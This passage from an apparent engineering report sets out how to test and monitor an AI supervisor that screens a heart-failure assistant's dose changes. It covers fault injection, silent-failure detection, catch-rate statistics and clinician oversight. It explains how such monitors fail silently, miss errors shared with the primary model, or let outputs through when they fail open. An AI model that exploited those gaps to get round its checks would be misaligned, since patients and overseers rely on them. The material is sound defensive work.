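Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, use similar checks in a prototype that lets AI agents read hospital devices and propose settings. Each proposal carries the device's identity, the requested setting, the policy version, a fingerprint of the device's state and an expiry time. In their tests, the software responded as expected to all 14 sequences, which included missing, invalid, stale, delayed and reordered data. For example, it refused a proposal based on a reading more than five seconds old. The devices were simulated and the prototype cannot operate any device, so the tests show that it refuses proposals correctly but not that it would act on them correctly.

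The last check and the release also have to happen together. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that change databases. In 36 runs, another program changed the data after the final check but before the agent acted. Every design that relied only on AI models' checks made the same 12 unsafe changes, and one that ran a partial set of fixed checks as a separate step made 16. A design that rechecked every condition in the same database transaction as the change (a transaction is a group of steps the database carries out as a unit) made no unsafe changes in 216 runs, including those 36.

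In the assistant, a high potassium result could arrive in the second between the verdict and the message. The release step could recheck the data and place the message in an outbox within one transaction, then send it immediately. A very short gap would remain, because the database cannot undo a text message once it is sent.

If the release step itself crashes, nothing reaches the patient, not even emergency warnings. The patient's app therefore needs its own rule, such as showing the fixed emergency warning and the clinic's number if it gets no reply within ten seconds.

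### What published fault tests have found

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, introduced faults into the tools that AI agents use to read and update simulated patient records. The faults included service errors, stale results, another patient's data and lost replies. On tasks that the agents had solved when the tools worked, they failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. MedGuard, a layer that checks the data and the result of each update, raised the success rate on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

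Retrying after a lost reply caused some of the clearest errors. In 60 runs, the software updated the record but the agent received only a timeout. An agent using the Qwen3-8B model with a simple retry rule created 51 duplicate entries, compared with five without the rule. The same agent created none with MedGuard, which looked for the new entry before retrying. But when Zhan and colleagues briefly hid the new entry from that search, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 runs.

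A safeguard can also improve one result while worsening another. With MedGuard, a Llama model completed more tasks safely, but its unsafe changes rose from 125 to 174 in 202 runs that required an action. On another set of tasks, a Qwen3.5 model's unsafe changes fell from 12 to zero, but its successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests. A clinician who sees only "verification failed" might have similar trouble, so the message should give the reason.

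Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, placed a checker between six AI agents and a simulated radiology record. High-severity errors, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side, occurred in 19.4% of runs without the checker and 13.2% of runs with fixed rules and an AI checker. Of the 595 actions these safeguards blocked, 404 (68%) would have been harmless. The main results do not include an outage of the checker.

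Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing an outage. In 36 runs, they made one data source stale and the other time out. Their most flexible design, which chooses its checks based on the state of the data, passed all 36 decisions to a simulated person. The simulation assumed that this person always decided safely, but a duty clinician at the end of a night shift may not.

All these results come from simulated records or test databases. None measures what happened to patients, or what clinicians did, when a clinical AI's supervisor stopped answering. Clinical evidence on this seems to be lacking, so for now each manufacturer has to produce its own.

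### The fault-injection plan

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see whether the system responds as specified. For the heart-failure assistant, testers would use a full copy of the system with invented patients and real phones.

| Fault | Expected response | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped service: testers shut the supervisor down for an hour | Template reminders and fixed warnings go out; dose changes go to the duty clinician | Time from each proposal to its fallback | Every warning out within 6 seconds; no dose change released unchecked |
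| Slow responses: verdicts arrive one second before or after each deadline | Verdicts in time count; a late "allow" releases nothing | Late verdicts that released an output | None; every late "block" reaches the duty clinician |
| Malformed or empty answers: blank text, half an answer, an error with a success code | The release step treats the verdict as missing | Bad answers accepted as "allow" | None |
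| Stale verdict: an "allow" that predates a new kidney result | The release step rejects it and asks for a new one | Stale verdicts accepted | None |
| Wrong patient: testers swap two patients' verdicts | The release step rejects both and alerts an engineer | Swapped verdicts accepted | None |
| Overload: ten times the usual number of proposals | The software limits retries and checks warnings first | Retries per proposal; slowest warning | Retries within the cap; every warning out within 6 seconds |
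| Partial network loss: at one clinic, requests reach the supervisor but replies do not return | That clinic uses the fallback; others continue | Messages per proposal on the test phones | Never more than one; no effect on other clinics |
| A supervisor that always says "allow" | Test cases expose it; the software holds all dose changes | Time to detection; dose changes released meanwhile | Detection within 15 minutes |
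| Recovery with a backlog: the supervisor restarts after four hours | Held dose changes lapse; the primary system makes new proposals | Old proposals sent; each patient's total wait | None sent; every decision within 4 hours |

Six seconds allows one second for sending after the five-second deadline for warnings.

Some of the malformed answers should arrive with the usual success code, because AI services often fail this way, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). Timing also deserves more tests than it usually gets. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of computer-controlled physical systems, found that most protective mechanisms deal with corrupted values and relatively few with timing.

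Tests should also combine faults. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in AI services, argues that engineers design and test controls such as retry limits under normal conditions, but that these controls are most likely to fail when the service is already degraded. Testers could therefore overload the assistant while the supervisor is restarting.

A supervisor that loses one reply in ten can cause different problems from one that is completely down. The circuit breaker described earlier opens after three timeouts in five minutes, so it would usually stay closed during such a fault, and nobody would page an engineer. The test plan should therefore vary the failure rate, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does.

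### Checking the tests themselves

A fault test can pass because the fault never happened. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) reports that the code used to force timeouts on AI agents for tax decisions had a defect, so the researchers replaced that whole set of results. Zhan and colleagues found that MedGuard made some requests before the agent acted, and these could use up a temporary fault intended for the agent. When they aimed the fault at the agent's request, MedGuard lowered one model's success by 2.75 percentage points, although it had helped that model in the standard test. Testers should record whether each fault occurred and which request it hit.

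Testers should also count outcomes independently of the system under test. In 2,400 fault runs, *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) recorded each effect in a separate ledger, because the software's log could show a single "ok" for two actions. For the assistant, the equivalent is counting the messages received on the test phones.

Scheduling failures in advance lets engineers repeat a failed test after a repair. *ContinuityBench* (2026) assigns each of its 150 conversations a predetermined failure at the user's final question, when losing the conversation's history does the most damage. An equally demanding test of the assistant would trigger the failure just after a patient reports chest pain.

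Sending 50 differently worded dose changes to a stopped server tests only one fault, so the tests need to vary the fault. The way faults are generated also affects which failures the tests reveal. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two methods on OpenStack, a widely used cloud system. Faults written by a language model caused more visible crashes, while those from a rule-based tool exposed more silent corruption. A manufacturer that used only the language model might therefore miss some of the failures that are hardest to notice in use.

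### A recovery with a backlog

Suppose testers stop the assistant's supervisor at 9:00 am and submit a dose change every eight minutes, starting at once. A clinician playing the duty role reviews them in order, taking ten minutes for each. When the supervisor restarts at 1:00 pm, she has decided 24 of the 30 changes and six are waiting. The testers have also planted four problems.

| Planted problem | Pass criterion |
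|---|---|
| At 11:00 am, the clinician rejects an increase | The assistant does not propose it again unless the patient's data change |
| At 12:30 pm, a potassium result arrives for a patient who is still waiting | Her new proposal takes account of it |
| At 1:01 pm, an "allow" arrives for a dose the clinician has already changed | The patient receives nothing |
| The release step crashes after recording a message but before sending it | The patient receives the message after the restart |

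The last problem comes from *ZeroGate* (2026), a system for authorising AI agents' actions. Its testers kill a process at the same point. After such a crash, the software may have no record of whether it sent the message. It should send the message again, which is safe if the message states the total dose.

This test would also reveal a gap in the specification. The oldest of the six waiting proposals arrived at 12:12 pm, so a clinician should decide on it by 4:12 pm. At 1:00 pm the software discards it, and a minute later the primary system makes a new one. If the supervisor returns an inconclusive result for the new proposal, a new four-hour deadline would end at 5:01 pm, 49 minutes after the original. Repeated supervisor crashes could delay the decision all day. The new proposal should therefore keep the first one's deadline.

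Testers can avoid waiting four hours for each run by moving the clock forward, as ZeroGate's testers do to check expiry. This would work for every part of the test that does not involve a real clinician.

### Finding a supervisor that always says "allow"

In the second worked test, the testers replace the assistant's supervisor at a random moment with a program that answers "allow" to everything. The release property cannot catch this silent failure, so the specification relies on sending the supervisor a plainly dangerous test case every 15 minutes. On average, the next test case exposes the fault 7.5 minutes after the replacement, and about one real dose change goes out unchecked in that time.

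Partial faults take longer to find. Suppose an update disables only the kidney check, and the software rotates through *m* test cases, sending one every *t* hours, of which only one tests kidney function. If *a* real dose changes arrive each hour, the average number released before detection is

*amt* / 2.

If eight cases are sent in rotation, one every 15 minutes, and there are 7.5 dose changes an hour, an average of 7.5 dose changes will occur before a particular case is next sent, or 15 in the worst case. Sending all eight every 15 minutes would cut the average to about one, but would add 768 checks a day to the supervisor's usual 2,000.

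The same test cases should continue after launch, when nobody knows in advance that the supervisor has failed. They need some precautions:

- The supervisor must not be able to tell them from real proposals. Only the release step should know which patients are invented.
- Their phone numbers must belong to the test team, in case the software sends a dangerous dose.
- Some must be plainly safe, because a supervisor that blocked everything would pass all the dangerous ones.

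A stalled laboratory feed needs its own test. If the invented patient's results arrive with the proposal, the supervisor will judge that case correctly even while it reads month-old results for everyone else. The hospital could send a new potassium result for the invented patient through the real laboratory system each hour and check that the verdict changes. A second supervisor might not reveal the fault if it reads the same feed. Across Zheng and colleagues' simulated faults, two different AI models reading the same data both approved 62.9% of unsafe proposals. When one of them read an independent source, the share that both approved fell to 22.9%.

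Test cases show that a supervisor is running, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it misses a plausible error. Eminovic and colleagues' checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks in development tests. In the main study, 17.4% of the runs that included misleading information still ended in a high-severity error with that checker in place.

Adding subtler test cases would help, but even a supervisor that works properly will sometimes miss some. If it normally blocks 98% of them and receives 96 a day, it will miss about two a day. The software should stop dose changes after a single miss only if the case was plainly dangerous. For subtler cases, it should base that decision on the weekly miss rate.

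### Testing with clinicians

Software tests can show that the message "Unchecked: supervisor down" appeared on a screen, but not that a clinician noticed it or acted differently because of it.

A simulated-use study can test how clinicians respond when the supervisor stops. Ten clinicians might each work a two-hour mock shift with invented patients. The supervisor stops after 30 minutes, and over the next 90 minutes each clinician receives 11 dose changes labelled "unchecked", two of them harmful, and one emergency warning. Observers record when she notices that the supervisor has stopped, whether she rings the patient concerned in the warning within 15 minutes, and whether she catches the harmful doses. Each review takes ten minutes, so she has time for only nine of the 11 dose changes, and observers also record which ones she leaves. Another ten clinicians could receive the same cases without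 the label to show whether it makes a difference. A study of this size can reveal a confusing screen but is too small to find a rare mistake.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of what such a study should look for. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's brain scan but tells nobody, assuming the AI will mark the scan as urgent. The AI was not designed for children, so the report is hours late. A nurse using the assistant in degraded mode could likewise assume the supervisor had checked a dose. The College also recommends training in which staff practise overriding wrong AI results away from patients, which the mock shift could also provide.

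### Silent running and outage drills

Before launch, the clinic can run the assistant in shadow mode, silently alongside usual care, as Kaiser Permanente plans to do. Four weeks would produce about 5,040 proposed dose changes and 560 emergency warnings. If 0.5% of verdicts were late, there would be about 25 late verdicts on dose changes but only three on warnings. The clinic can safely collect more by switching the supervisor off for several hours. But staff don't have to clear a queue in shadow mode, so the test cannot show whether they would keep up with one.

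After launch, a planned outage drill can test the fallback with real work. The safest way is to leave the supervisor running but hide its verdicts on dose changes from the release step for an hour. Seven or eight real dose changes then go to the duty clinician, as they would in an outage. A second clinician can see the hidden verdicts and steps in if the first approves a dose that the supervisor would have blocked. Emergency warnings should stay out of the live drill, because a patient should not receive a less specific warning for the sake of a test. Testers can use invented patients for those warnings instead.

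The clinic might hold a drill every three months and after any major change in software or staffing. Some drills could take place at night, when one doctor may be covering several wards. The drill leader records how long the duty clinician took to respond, how many decisions met the four-hour deadline and whether anyone bypassed the queue. The drill should stop at once if a real emergency needs the same staff.

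### What to measure after launch

The triggers below are examples for the heart-failure clinic.

| Measure | How to count it | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate | Fallbacks per 100 proposals, by output type and cause | Five late verdicts on dose changes in a day | An engineer investigates that day |
| Time without supervision | Time without usable verdicts; for a silent failure, count from the last passed test | Two hours in one outage, or four in a month | Page a second clinician; review the supplier's performance |
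| Authorised bypass rate | Overrides per 100 held or blocked dose changes | Three in a week for the same cause | The manufacturer fixes the cause |
| Uncontrolled bypasses | Messages or dose changes with no matching release record or clinician's decision | One | Hold all dose changes until the manufacturer finds the route |
| Harm from withheld outputs | Missed deadlines; patients who got worse while waiting | One missed deadline or one serious injury | A clinician reviews the case; the clinic changes the deadline or staffing |

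A trigger should rarely go off by chance. If 0.5% of verdicts are late at random, the assistant averages about 0.9 late dose verdicts a day. A trigger set at five late dose verdicts in one day would then go off by chance less than once a year, while one set at three would go off about every 16 days, and staff would soon ignore it.

To find uncontrolled bypasses, the clinic can compare the phone company's list of delivered messages with the release records each day. That would miss a nurse who phones a patient with a new dose, so the clinic should also look for prescriptions that changed without a matching record.

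The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to get processing times and failure rates from their AI suppliers. In its illustrative example, the rate at which radiologists disagree with an AI rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The College lets each hospital set its own thresholds and lists temporary suspension among the possible responses.

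The College also describes a breast-screening AI that began flagging nearly half of all examinations, three times as many as before, after an update to the mammography machine's software. A supervisor's block rate could also rise after a change to the laboratory system. The clinic should therefore watch for a rise in blocks as well as the sudden lack of them that suggests a silent failure.

Harm from withheld outputs is the hardest to measure, because a withheld message leaves patients nothing to complain about. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report from the MHRA, the UK's medical-device regulator, describes SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. It gave no seriously misleading answers in 333 tests, compared with six in 80 for a general GPT model. But in 35 of the 333 (10.5%), it responded that it could not answer although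 the information was there. A test that counted only seriously misleading answers would have missed these omissions. The developer later revised the tool to reduce them.

The clinic could count hospital admissions in the week after a held dose change, but comparing these patients directly with others would be misleading. Patients with inconclusive verdicts are probably sicker, so they would have more admissions even if the wait did no harm. Outages allow a fairer comparison, because a crashed server usually affects patients regardless of how ill they are. The clinic could compare patients whose proposals arrived during an outage with those whose proposals arrived at the same hour in the weeks before and after. One clinic would have too few cases to detect a small difference, so the manufacturer should combine the results from all its clinics.

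## How much evidence a claimed protection needs

Fault tests show whether the heart-failure assistant responds as specified when its supervisor fails. The manufacturer also has to show how many unsafe proposals the supervisor catches when it is working. The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the manufacturer claims about the supervisor, because one that only raises alarms can do less harm when it is wrong than one that decides alone which doses reach patients.

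### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that the supervisor only monitors. The risk file does not count it as reducing risk, so the manufacturer has to show that the product is acceptably safe with the supervisor switched off, for instance because a clinician approves every dose change. The main evidence needed about the supervisor itself is that it cannot delay, alter or drop a message, and that stopping it changes nothing that patients receive. The manufacturer should also check whether clinicians approve doses faster when the supervisor is running, which would mean they are relying on it even though it is not counted as reducing risk.

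A stronger claim is that the supervisor is one of several controls. Suppose clinicians catch 80% of unsafe dose changes and the supervisor catches 90%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of unsafe changes get past both. But if clinicians relax because the supervisor is there and catch only 50%, then 5% get past both. The manufacturer therefore has to test the controls together and claim only their combined effect.

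The strongest claim is that the supervisor replaces clinician review, which is ARPA-H's aim for ADVOCATE. Any unsafe dose that the supervisor allows then goes straight to the patient. The manufacturer has to show that the supervisor and its fallback together let through no more unsafe doses than clinicians do in ordinary working conditions, and that the remaining risk is itself acceptable. The IDx-DR trial is a good model for this. Much of the early evidence for DERM came from use with a second reader, so it better supports a claim that the software is one control among several.

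| | Monitors only | One control among several | Replaces clinician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in the risk file | None | A modest reduction in risk, such as tenfold | All the protection that review gave |
| Evidence that it catches unsafe outputs | Optional | Several hundred unsafe cases, with the other controls in place | Thousands of unsafe cases, and a comparison with clinicians on the same cases |
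| Evidence about missing verdicts | Stopping it changes nothing that patients receive | Fault injection and a measured fallback rate | The same, plus a test that staff can handle the fallback cases |
| Checks after launch | An alarm if it stops | Regular test cases | Regular test cases, and clinicians reading a sample of released outputs |

### Two standards that link rigour to risk

Industrial engineers have long matched evidence to claims in this way. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function needed no more than once a year, the levels are as follows.

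| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

An engineer who claims a higher level has to develop the system more rigorously. The standard highly recommends tests that run every statement in the program at SIL 2 and every branch at SIL 3. The assessors also have to be more independent, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, an engineer can claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system that does not meet the safety standard. A manufacturer of clinical AI could apply the same limit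 to a supervisor that it had tested but not developed as safety software.

IEC 61508 excludes medical equipment that complies with medical equipment safety standards, so here it is a precedent, not a requirement. Its limits are hard to meet for a supervisor in constant use. For functions in frequent use, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If 1% of the assistant's 180 daily dose changes are unsafe, a supervisor that catches 95% of them misses one about every 11 days, and one that catches 99.9% misses one about every 18 months. The comparison is rough because the misses are spread across all the clinic's patients, but it shows that a supervisor with a high catch rate can still fall far short of what an industrial safety claim requires.

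The standard's code tests don't transfer well to a supervisor built on a language model. Such a model runs much the same code whatever the question, so a test can run every statement in the code and reveal almost nothing about the model's judgement. The release step is ordinary code and can meet these requirements, but the manufacturer needs results from large numbers of cases for the model.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical-device software, classifies software by the harm it could contribute to. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury and needs the most detailed design and testing. Class B software could contribute to a less serious injury at worst, and Class A software creates no unacceptable risk. Since a 2015 amendment, manufacturers have assigned the class after considering controls outside the software, such as hardware, a clinical procedure or an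 independent software system. A supervisor could therefore lower the primary system's class.

The manufacturer cannot avoid the strict requirements altogether, because software that carries out a risk control takes its class from the hazard it controls. If a wrong diuretic dose could seriously injure a patient, the supervisor and the release step would both be Class C. A lower class for the primary system probably would not reduce the documentation FDA expects.

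The standard also requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail. On a literal reading, this means assuming that every dose the primary system proposes is unsafe. A supervisor that catches 95% of them would release nine unsafe doses a day, so it could hardly justify a lower class. A fixed limit in the release step would be more convincing. If that step rejected any dose above a maximum set by the patient's clinician, the primary system could not cause an overdose beyond that limit, however badly it failed.

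### How many unsafe outputs reach patients

An unsafe proposal can reach a patient in two ways. Either the supervisor wrongly allows it, or no usable verdict arrives and the fallback lets it through. Let

- *e* be the share of proposals that are unsafe,
- *a* the share that get a usable verdict,
- *s* the share of unsafe proposals that the supervisor stops when it gives a usable verdict,
- *b* the share of unsafe proposals that the fallback lets through when there is none.

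The share of all proposals that are unsafe and still reach patients is then

*e* × [*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*b*].

If the software fails closed and nobody releases the output, *b* is 0. If it fails open, *b* is 1. If a clinician reviews the held outputs and catches 80% of the unsafe ones, *b* is 0.2.

The assistant proposes about 65,700 dose changes a year, of which 657 are unsafe if *e* is 1%. If 99.5% of proposals get usable verdicts, the number of unsafe changes that reach patients each year is as follows.

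| Share of unsafe changes stopped (*s*) | Fail closed | Clinician reviews held changes | Fail open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| 95% | 33 | 33 | 36 |
| 99% | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

When the supervisor stops 95% of unsafe changes, failing open adds only 10% to the number that get through, because the supervisor wrongly approves far more unsafe changes than get through when it gives no verdict. When it stops 99.9%, failing open multiplies that number by six. A manufacturer that improves its supervisor therefore has to reassess the fallback, because one that was good enough for the old version may undo most of the gain.

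Failing open also limits the risk reduction the manufacturer can claim. With 0.5% of verdicts missing, even a perfect supervisor would let through one unsafe change in 200, so it could not reduce the risk by more than a factor of 200. Halving the number of missing verdicts would prevent between one and two unsafe changes a year, while raising *s* from 99.9% to 99.99% would prevent fewer than one.

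The clinician's column is also a reason to test the people in the fallback, because at 99.9%, half of the unsafe changes that get through come from the 0.5% of cases that a clinician reviewed.

The formula leaves out the harm from withholding sound outputs, so it always favours failing closed. It cannot replace comparing the two harms for each kind of output.

### When failures happen together

The formula is exact if the manufacturer measures *a*, *s* and *b* on the unsafe proposals that the primary system makes, under the conditions in which it makes them. In practice, the manufacturer is likely to take *a* from server logs, *s* from planted test cases and *b* from a mock shift. Combining these figures assumes that the failures are independent. A missing verdict must be no more likely for an unsafe proposal than for a safe one, the supervisor must catch the primary system's real errors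 as often as it catches planted ones, and the fallback must work as well in a crisis as in the mock shift.

A shared model or data source breaks the second assumption. Suppose the supervisor stops 95% of planted errors, but a fifth of the primary system's real errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and the supervisor stops none of those. If it stops 95% of the rest, it catches 76% of real errors and misses 24%, nearly five times the 5% that the test suggested. Two systems built on the same language model could plausibly share such a misunderstanding about a rare drug. Using different models helps less if both read the same stalled laboratory feed. The manufacturer should therefore collect real errors from the primary system and report the supervisor's catch rate for those separately.

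Difficult cases violate the first assumption. In the earlier example of 1,000 scored dose changes, 95% got a usable verdict, but only 70% of the harmful ones did. If the software failed open on inconclusive verdicts, 55% of the harmful changes would reach patients. The formula would have predicted 39% using the overall figure of 95%.

Overload can affect several terms at once. In another invented example, the hospital's computers run badly for one hour in every 100. In those hours, missing data raises the share of proposals that are unsafe from 1% to 5%, and the share that get a usable verdict falls from 99.9% to 60%. The yearly average for usable verdicts is still 99.5%. If the supervisor stops 99.9% of unsafe changes when it gives a usable verdict, and the software fails open when it doesn't, about three and a half times as many unsafe changes reach patients as the formula gives with yearly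 averages. Nearly all the excess comes from the bad hours.

If the software fails closed instead, the yearly averages give almost the right answer, because missing verdicts no longer release anything. This further advantage of failing closed for dose changes disappears if the held changes go to a clinician already overloaded by the same computer trouble, since *b* then rises just as more cases reach her. A manufacturer can handle this by calculating the formula separately for ordinary and bad hours and adding the results.

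### How many unsafe cases to test

Suppose the supervisor misses a share *m* of unsafe proposals. The chance that it misses none of *n* unrelated unsafe cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of *m* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, which is approximately

*m* = 3 / *n*.

If the supervisor misses none of 300 unsafe cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below about 0.1% takes 3,000 unsafe cases with no misses. If the supervisor misses any, the test needs more cases to support the same limit.

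| Misses in the test | Unsafe cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

To have a good chance of passing, the supervisor needs a true miss rate well below the limit. A supervisor with a true miss rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only about 5% of the time, compared with about 74% for one with a rate of 0.01%.

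A claim of a tenfold reduction needs far less evidence. The manufacturer could test the supervisor on 300 unsafe cases and allow up to 20 misses. Passing would show a miss rate below 10%, and a supervisor with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about nine times in ten. Passing a test of 30 cases with no misses allowed would show the same thing, but the same supervisor would fail that test more than three times in four.

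Only unsafe cases count towards these totals. If 1% of proposed dose changes are unsafe, the assistant would have to make about 30,000 real proposals to produce 300 unsafe ones, which would take five and a half months. Producing 3,000 unsafe ones would take over four and a half years. Clinicians would also have to identify which proposals were unsafe.

Planted cases are quicker, but they have to differ from one another. If testers write 30 unsafe cases and reword each one 100 times, the supervisor may get all 100 versions of a case right or wrong together. Missing none of the 3,000 might then show only that the miss rate is below about 10%, the same as missing none of 30. This limit also applies to any group of patients with only 30 cases in the test. A manufacturer claiming a miss rate below 1% for patients with kidney disease needs about 300 unsafe cases from those patients.

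Small changes after launch are hard to detect for the same reason. The AI Airlock is a programme in which the UK regulator, the MHRA, works through difficult questions with developers before setting rules. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends performance thresholds that are both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. For the assistant, a rise in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would double the number of patients harmed by the supervisor's misses. But at 657 unsafe proposals a year, expected misses would rise only from 0.7 to 1.3, which no single clinic could distinguish from chance.

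### Having a clinician review everything

A manufacturer could avoid much of this work by having a clinician approve every output. This also makes responsibility clearer, because a named professional has accepted each decision. *AI In Healthcare*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, summarises 761 responses to a UK call for evidence on regulating medical AI. Respondents wanted AI to augment clinical decisions, not replace them, and between 77% and 88% of each group considered liability law insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. As long as it is unclear who is liable when an unreviewed output harms a patient, a hospital has good reason to want a clinician's approval.

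The public also expects human oversight. The call for evidence was part of the work of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA set up to advise on future rules. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and the Health Foundation held workshops for it with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. These views matter even if a supervisor proves more accurate than clinicians, because patients who distrust the assistant may ignore its messages.

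Clinicians can also catch errors that nobody anticipated. A nurse who knows that a patient's husband has just died may wonder whether the patient has stopped eating, which would make a higher diuretic dose dangerous. A supervisor that checks only weights, drugs and kidney results has no access to this information.

All three arguments assume that the reviewer really examines the output. Trials of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, give reason to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

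| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect among 457 US clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases. They were right 73% of the time unaided. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased model's output did little to help.

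Neither trial involved real patients or a clinician approving dose changes for months. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be in a good product. The trials could therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer who meets one unsafe proposal in 100 has less reason to stay alert than one who meets 12 in 40.

The Airlock report warns that users who grow familiar with a consistently accurate system "may trend toward applying less scrutiny", so human oversight may not work as a fixed safety control. The MHRA drew the report's insights from work with seven developers, including case studies and simulation workshops. This is weaker evidence than a trial measuring clinicians' error rates over time, but it fits the declining scrutiny among nurses who double-checked high-risk drugs.

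Clinicians can have other reasons to agree with a machine. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra documentation and, if the AI was right, liability for a late diagnosis. The clinician may therefore accept the result even when she has examined the case carefully and trusts her own judgement.

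*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) goes further, citing studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning tasks than people with access to the same AI. The article acknowledges that such tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The tasks also leave out what the nurse knew about her patient, so the results are weak evidence for removing her from the process.

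Duke Health's *Comment* reports four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients: she must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene. Reviewing the assistant's 180 daily dose changes at ten minutes each would take 30 hours of clinicians' time a day, so one clinician could not have enough time even if she met the other three conditions.

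The manufacturer should therefore measure the catch rate of human reviewers, just as it measures the supervisor's. Testers can add invented unsafe proposals to the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers approve. If reviewers caught 80%, about 131 of the assistant's 657 unsafe dose changes would reach patients each year, compared with 33 for a supervisor that caught 95% and failed closed. If reviewers caught 98%, about 13 would reach patients, and the manufacturer should keep the reviewers.

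For a new product, a small clinic or a drug with little data, it is better for clinicians to review everything, because nobody yet knows how often the supervisor is wrong. As evidence builds up, clinicians could focus on the cases where their review helps most, such as patients with several illnesses.

Reading a random sample of released outputs is a weaker substitute for the test cases than it appears. If the supervisor caught 95% of unsafe dose changes, a clinician who read 20 released dose changes a day would find an unsafe one about once in 100 days. If the supervisor started allowing everything, she would find one about every five days. The sample can reveal such a failure, but more slowly than the test cases. It may also reveal kinds of error that the test cases do not cover.

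### Staged authorisation in the UK

The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares one of them, staged authorisation by the regulator, to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and "tight guardrails", and the model would have to prove safe in practice before it received fuller authorisation for wider use. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life.

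HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes how the early stages could involve healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls while they gather evidence. It also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out the risk controls each side commits to, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". For the assistant, such a contract could state how many held dose changes an outage creates and who reviews them at night.

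The Commission also recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors in designing and testing AI devices. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. Such guidance could cover automation bias and how clinicians respond to a label such as "unchecked".

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response sets ten priorities for the next year, including risk controls for real-world use, stronger checks after launch and earlier access for patients. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that accepting the recommendations does not immediately change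 the law. Gazeta News' *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that the government promises a preliminary implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027.

The MHRA's summary of the recommendations doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to move from one stage to the next. A manufacturer could use the three claims to propose an amount. The numbers below are examples for the assistant's dose changes.

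| Stage | Supervisor's role | Clinicians' role | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
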